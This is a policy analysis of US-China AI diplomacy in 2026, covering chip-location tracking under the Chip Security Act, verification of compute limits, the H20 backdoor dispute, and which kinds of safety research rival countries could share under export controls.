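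The agreements also require almost nothing of either government. Both have promised to meet, to warn each other about incidents they have not defined, and to keep humans in charge of decisions that their generals would want to make anyway. Neither has to slow a training run or let an inspector into a data centre. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their faith in AI as a source of power makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

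The dialogue requires little of either country, but that can't fully explain its survival, because the Geneva talks required even less and still lapsed. By 2026, both presidents had come to want a stable relationship and had a trade truce to protect. AI had also become more frightening, with Mythos in April and the Hugging Face attack in July. The dialogue seems to survive both because it requires little and because it is part of a relationship that both leaders value for other reasons. That makes it fairly resistant to new chip rules, but vulnerable to a tariff war or a crisis over Taiwan.

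The talks also bear on whether export controls make China want limits. In the worked example, a leader that expects to win has little reason to offer an even deal, and Trump said he did not want guardrails because the United States was ahead. China has spoken more warmly about safety but has not used these meetings to ask for a cap. The United States has shown no interest in making a real offer, so Beijing's response to one is unknown.

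An agreement that required both sides to give something up would be a better test. Bessent's idea of exchanging pre-release testing methods might qualify, since a government that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities also reveals something about what its models can do. If China took part in such exchanges after the February deadline, while its companies were losing access to rented chips, the case for coexistence would be much stronger.

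### The meeting due in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unresolved issue from Shenzhen is trade. The two governments still have to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens when their truce expires on 10 January 2027.

The G20 summit is an unlikely place for a broader agreement on AI. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. The two leaders could still use it to define what counts as an AI incident and decide who will answer when the other side calls. If they let the truce lapse instead, the AI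 dialogue would lose the trade talks it has relied on since September.

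## Chip tracking and shared safety research under export controls

The agreements of 2026 require so little that chip controls barely interfere with them. Verifying a compute limit or testing models together would be harder, because inspectors and researchers would handle chips and technical knowledge that the export rules restrict.

### How to check where a chip is

The simplest way to check that chips are where they should be is to visit the data centre and count them. A trusted company can also certify that it still has all its chips. A third method is to measure remotely how quickly a chip responds to a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip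 is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. However, anyone who extracts the chip's key could keep a copy near the server while the chip works somewhere else. A chip that stays offline doesn't reply, and its owner can say it is broken. So these pings work best if inspectors visit the sites where chips have stopped replying.

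The chip industry has publicly questioned whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirements, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already offers customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

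### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use checks of this kind. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government only about $12 million through 2031. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that by 9 December it was one of three chip bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

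In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, set out a detailed version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be an audit, a company's certification, a ping or another method that officials found reliable, and officials could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. Commerce could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. It could waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chipmakers.

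The amendment does not direct officials to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware, but it does not clearly forbid them from doing so, which could matter to a foreign buyer worried about remote shutdown.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal training, points out two weaknesses in the version the committee passed in March. That version calls for "periodic" audits, which could give a smuggler time to move chips into place before the inspectors arrive. It also gives Commerce a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original 2025 bill. If the bill becomes law this month, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030. Huizenga's June text is weaker in another way, because it only allows Commerce to demand reports of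 chips that failed a check, while the March version required companies to report them.

### Using the same checks for a limit on compute

Enforcing a compute limit would require some of the same information as enforcing an anti-smuggling law, because inspectors can work out the largest training run a site could do from the number of chips it has. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second at its peak, and large training runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 300,000 H100s would reach the limit in a little over three months, while 10,000 would take about eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest sites, provided they knew that the small ones were not secretly working together.

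| What inspectors would need to know | What the June version of the Act would provide |
|---|---|
| Where American chips are in other countries | Checks on newly exported chips, and perhaps a register |
| How many chips the United States has | Nothing, because it exempts chips in the United States |
| How many chips China has | Signs that exported chips may have been diverted there, but no count of Huawei's |
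| What the chips are computing | Nothing |

Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. The register would be a useful start, but the table shows how much would be missing. China would hardly accept a limit that counted its chips but not America's, and a count alone can't show whether chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. An inspector would also need records of what the chips had been doing and a way to detect false records.

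Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting to others. This system could enforce a compute limit directly, since unlicensed chips could not join a large training run. It would also give the licence issuer something very close to a kill switch.

### The H20 and the fear of backdoors

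On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. About two weeks earlier, Washington had promised to allow sales of the H20 again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The original Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May.

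Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches either, and argued that building either into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It may have been sincerely worried, or looking for a reason to steer customers to Huawei, or both.

The accusation is a problem for verification even if it was false. A location check depends on software that the chip's designer can usually update. Beijing would have to trust an American company not to add anything else, which would be especially hard when that company's government openly wants to keep China behind. Washington would have the same worry about a check built into Huawei's chips, which might report that they were idle when they were training a model.

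*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger. If two rivals develop a verification system together, one of them could hide a "verification backdoor" in it and use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Some proposed devices would also work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor.

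The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem. Its members used only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the plane or supply its own plane instead. The equivalent for AI might be a separate measuring device that both governments helped design and could take apart. This would take longer to build than an update to Nvidia's software, but Beijing would have much less reason to reject it.

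Some checks, such as satellite estimates, need no device. The high end of Epoch AI's satellite estimate for Huawei's Horinger data centre was almost four times the low end. That is accurate enough for choosing which sites to visit, but probably not for confirming that a country is keeping to a limit.

### Do controls keep the supply chain visible?

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls keep verification possible. As long as most advanced chips are designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC, a few companies' records show roughly how many exist and who bought them. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory also keep China from building a large supply of chips that those records would not cover.

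Critics reply that the controls are pushing China to build such a supply. MacCarthy thinks the controls mainly help Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. A Chinese company that buys from Huawei leaves no record with an American supplier, and foreign governments can't require Huawei to install a tracker.

The two claims are partly about different controls. Restrictions on equipment make it harder for China to produce chips, while restrictions on finished chips give Chinese customers more reason to want Chinese-made ones. A ban on chip sales also keeps out the hardware that American officials could most easily track. Restricting remote access has a similar effect, since the owner of a rented chip can see who is using it and roughly how much. The November rule may therefore replace some visible Chinese computing with computing that is harder to see. But selling China more chips might not have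 stopped it from building its own, since Beijing turned most of the H200s away.

Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but for verification the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total supply. At the same 40% of peak speed, the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year could complete the forbidden training run in about 33 days. Even 230,000, or 1% of Nvidia's output this year, could do it in a little over four months.

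Export controls can't make a compute limit verifiable without China's consent, although they may reduce how much there is to verify. Inspectors would need access to Huawei's production records and to large Chinese data centres, and Beijing would decide whether to let them in. Monitoring a Chinese supply chain may still be possible, because chip factories are large and few companies can run them.

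Tracking might eventually let Washington relax some of its controls. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented better detection of smuggling as a way to allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. Under Huizenga's version, Commerce would still be asked to recommend such changes. Malaysia or Brazil could then get chips more easily by proving that the chips remain there, but China would gain nothing because the checks are meant to show that the chips are not in China.

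### Which safety research rivals can share

Joint research raises a different problem, because knowledge can't be taken back once a rival has it. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by tampering with a shared system. They assess four areas of research against these risks.

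| Area | Main dangers | Safer kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; hidden backdoors | Confirming facts that both sides have already declared |
| Shared protocols | Governments or companies shape a standard to suit themselves | Common definitions, incident reporting, risk procedures |
| Shared infrastructure | A rival uses the computers or software to build stronger AI, or tampers with them | General software for running tests |
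| Evaluations | Tests reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model, or expose weak points in national defences | Testing for false or biased output; making tests more reliable |

The paper rates verification and protocols as the safest areas for cooperation. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used doesn't make the model better. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they need not reveal secrets. These are reasoned judgements about technical risks, and the paper doesn't measure the benefits or decide which area would be most worthwhile.

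The ranking suggests that writing a common definition of an incident would be a sensible next step for the incident channel agreed in September. Bucknall and colleagues include such a definition among the protocols they think rivals could work on, and writing one would not require either country to relax an export control.

Exchanging tests for dangerous abilities would be harder but may be more useful. To find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack, testers try to get the best possible performance out of it. The prompts and tools that achieve this could help a rival make its own model more capable. A good test also gives anyone trying to build a cyberweapon a way to measure progress. So Bessent's idea of exchanging pre-release testing methods could be fairly safe or quite risky, depending on how much detail the experts share.

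### Safer AI in a rival's hands

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that safety research often also improves capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it more polite or useful, but can just as well teach it Communist Party ideology. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, because efficiency partly makes up for the chips they can't buy. A safety project could therefore weaken the export controls.

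RAND compares this to permissive action links, locks that prevent someone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union, since an accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons design secrets. But American officials later refused to share the locks with Pakistan because they feared that Pakistan would then feel safer keeping its weapons ready for use, which would increase the overall danger.

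China might likewise use AI in more military systems if AI became slightly more reliable. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. If a technique cuts the risk of an accident in each use by 25%, but China then uses AI in a third more places, the total risk is unchanged, and any further growth increases it. Stafford and colleagues' model of risky technology races has the same feature.

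For that reason, RAND prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. China has useful experience with incident reporting, which its main AI regulations already required in some form when RAND wrote. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of what Americans know, but thinks even a few months' delay could matter if AI begins to advance much faster.

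Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, is more willing to share technical work. He thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". He suggests that ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its operator's control are among the most valuable things to exchange. He also expects some future safety advances to come from China, and the United States would benefit from these if an exchange were in place.

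His percentages are only illustrative, since nobody can measure safety that precisely. They are a better response to the worry about more capable models than to the worry about drivers going faster, which concerns how China would use a safer model. That second worry is strongest for military systems and weakest for accidents inside a laboratory. Americans would be better off if a Chinese developer knew how to test for the risk of its model escaping control. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since Sheehan would fall back on discussing general approaches to testing if technical exchanges proved too risky.

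### What the export rules allow

American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, or basic research that scientists intend to publish without restrictions. American and Chinese researchers can therefore write papers together, discuss them at conferences and use the same open-source tests. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

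Sharing private technical material, by contrast, may require a licence, depending on what it is and who receives it. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country. Bucknall and colleagues describe how researchers may have to check both the subject of their work and their partners' names against government lists.

Being on the Entity List does not by itself bar a Chinese institution from joint testing, because Americans can still talk to it and work with it on public material. For example, an American team and a listed Chinese laboratory could run published tests on an open-weight model and compare results. The Americans would probably need a licence to hand over unpublished testing software, and might well be refused.

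US export controls affect Chinese institutions that matter for international safety cooperation. The developer Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. In March 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic AI risks a year earlier.

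Chip controls also affect the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest. Joint work on verification may require detailed knowledge of how advanced chips work, and the United States restricts unpublished technology for making such chips. The November rule on remote access could restrict a shared computing cluster for safety research if a Chinese company used enough of it. China's proposed controls on AI exports could create similar problems for Chinese researchers.

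When export rules are unclear, organizations may exclude people whom the law allows to take part. In 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering association, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals after the US government added the company to the Entity List. It reversed the decision within days, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. American companies had also been staying away from standards meetings that Huawei attended, so the department later wrote an exception that lets them share certain technology with listed firms while developing technical standards. It could write a similar exception for agreed safety tests, covering the testing software but not the model or the chips. That would let a listed laboratory take part without loosening the controls on anything it could use to train a stronger model.
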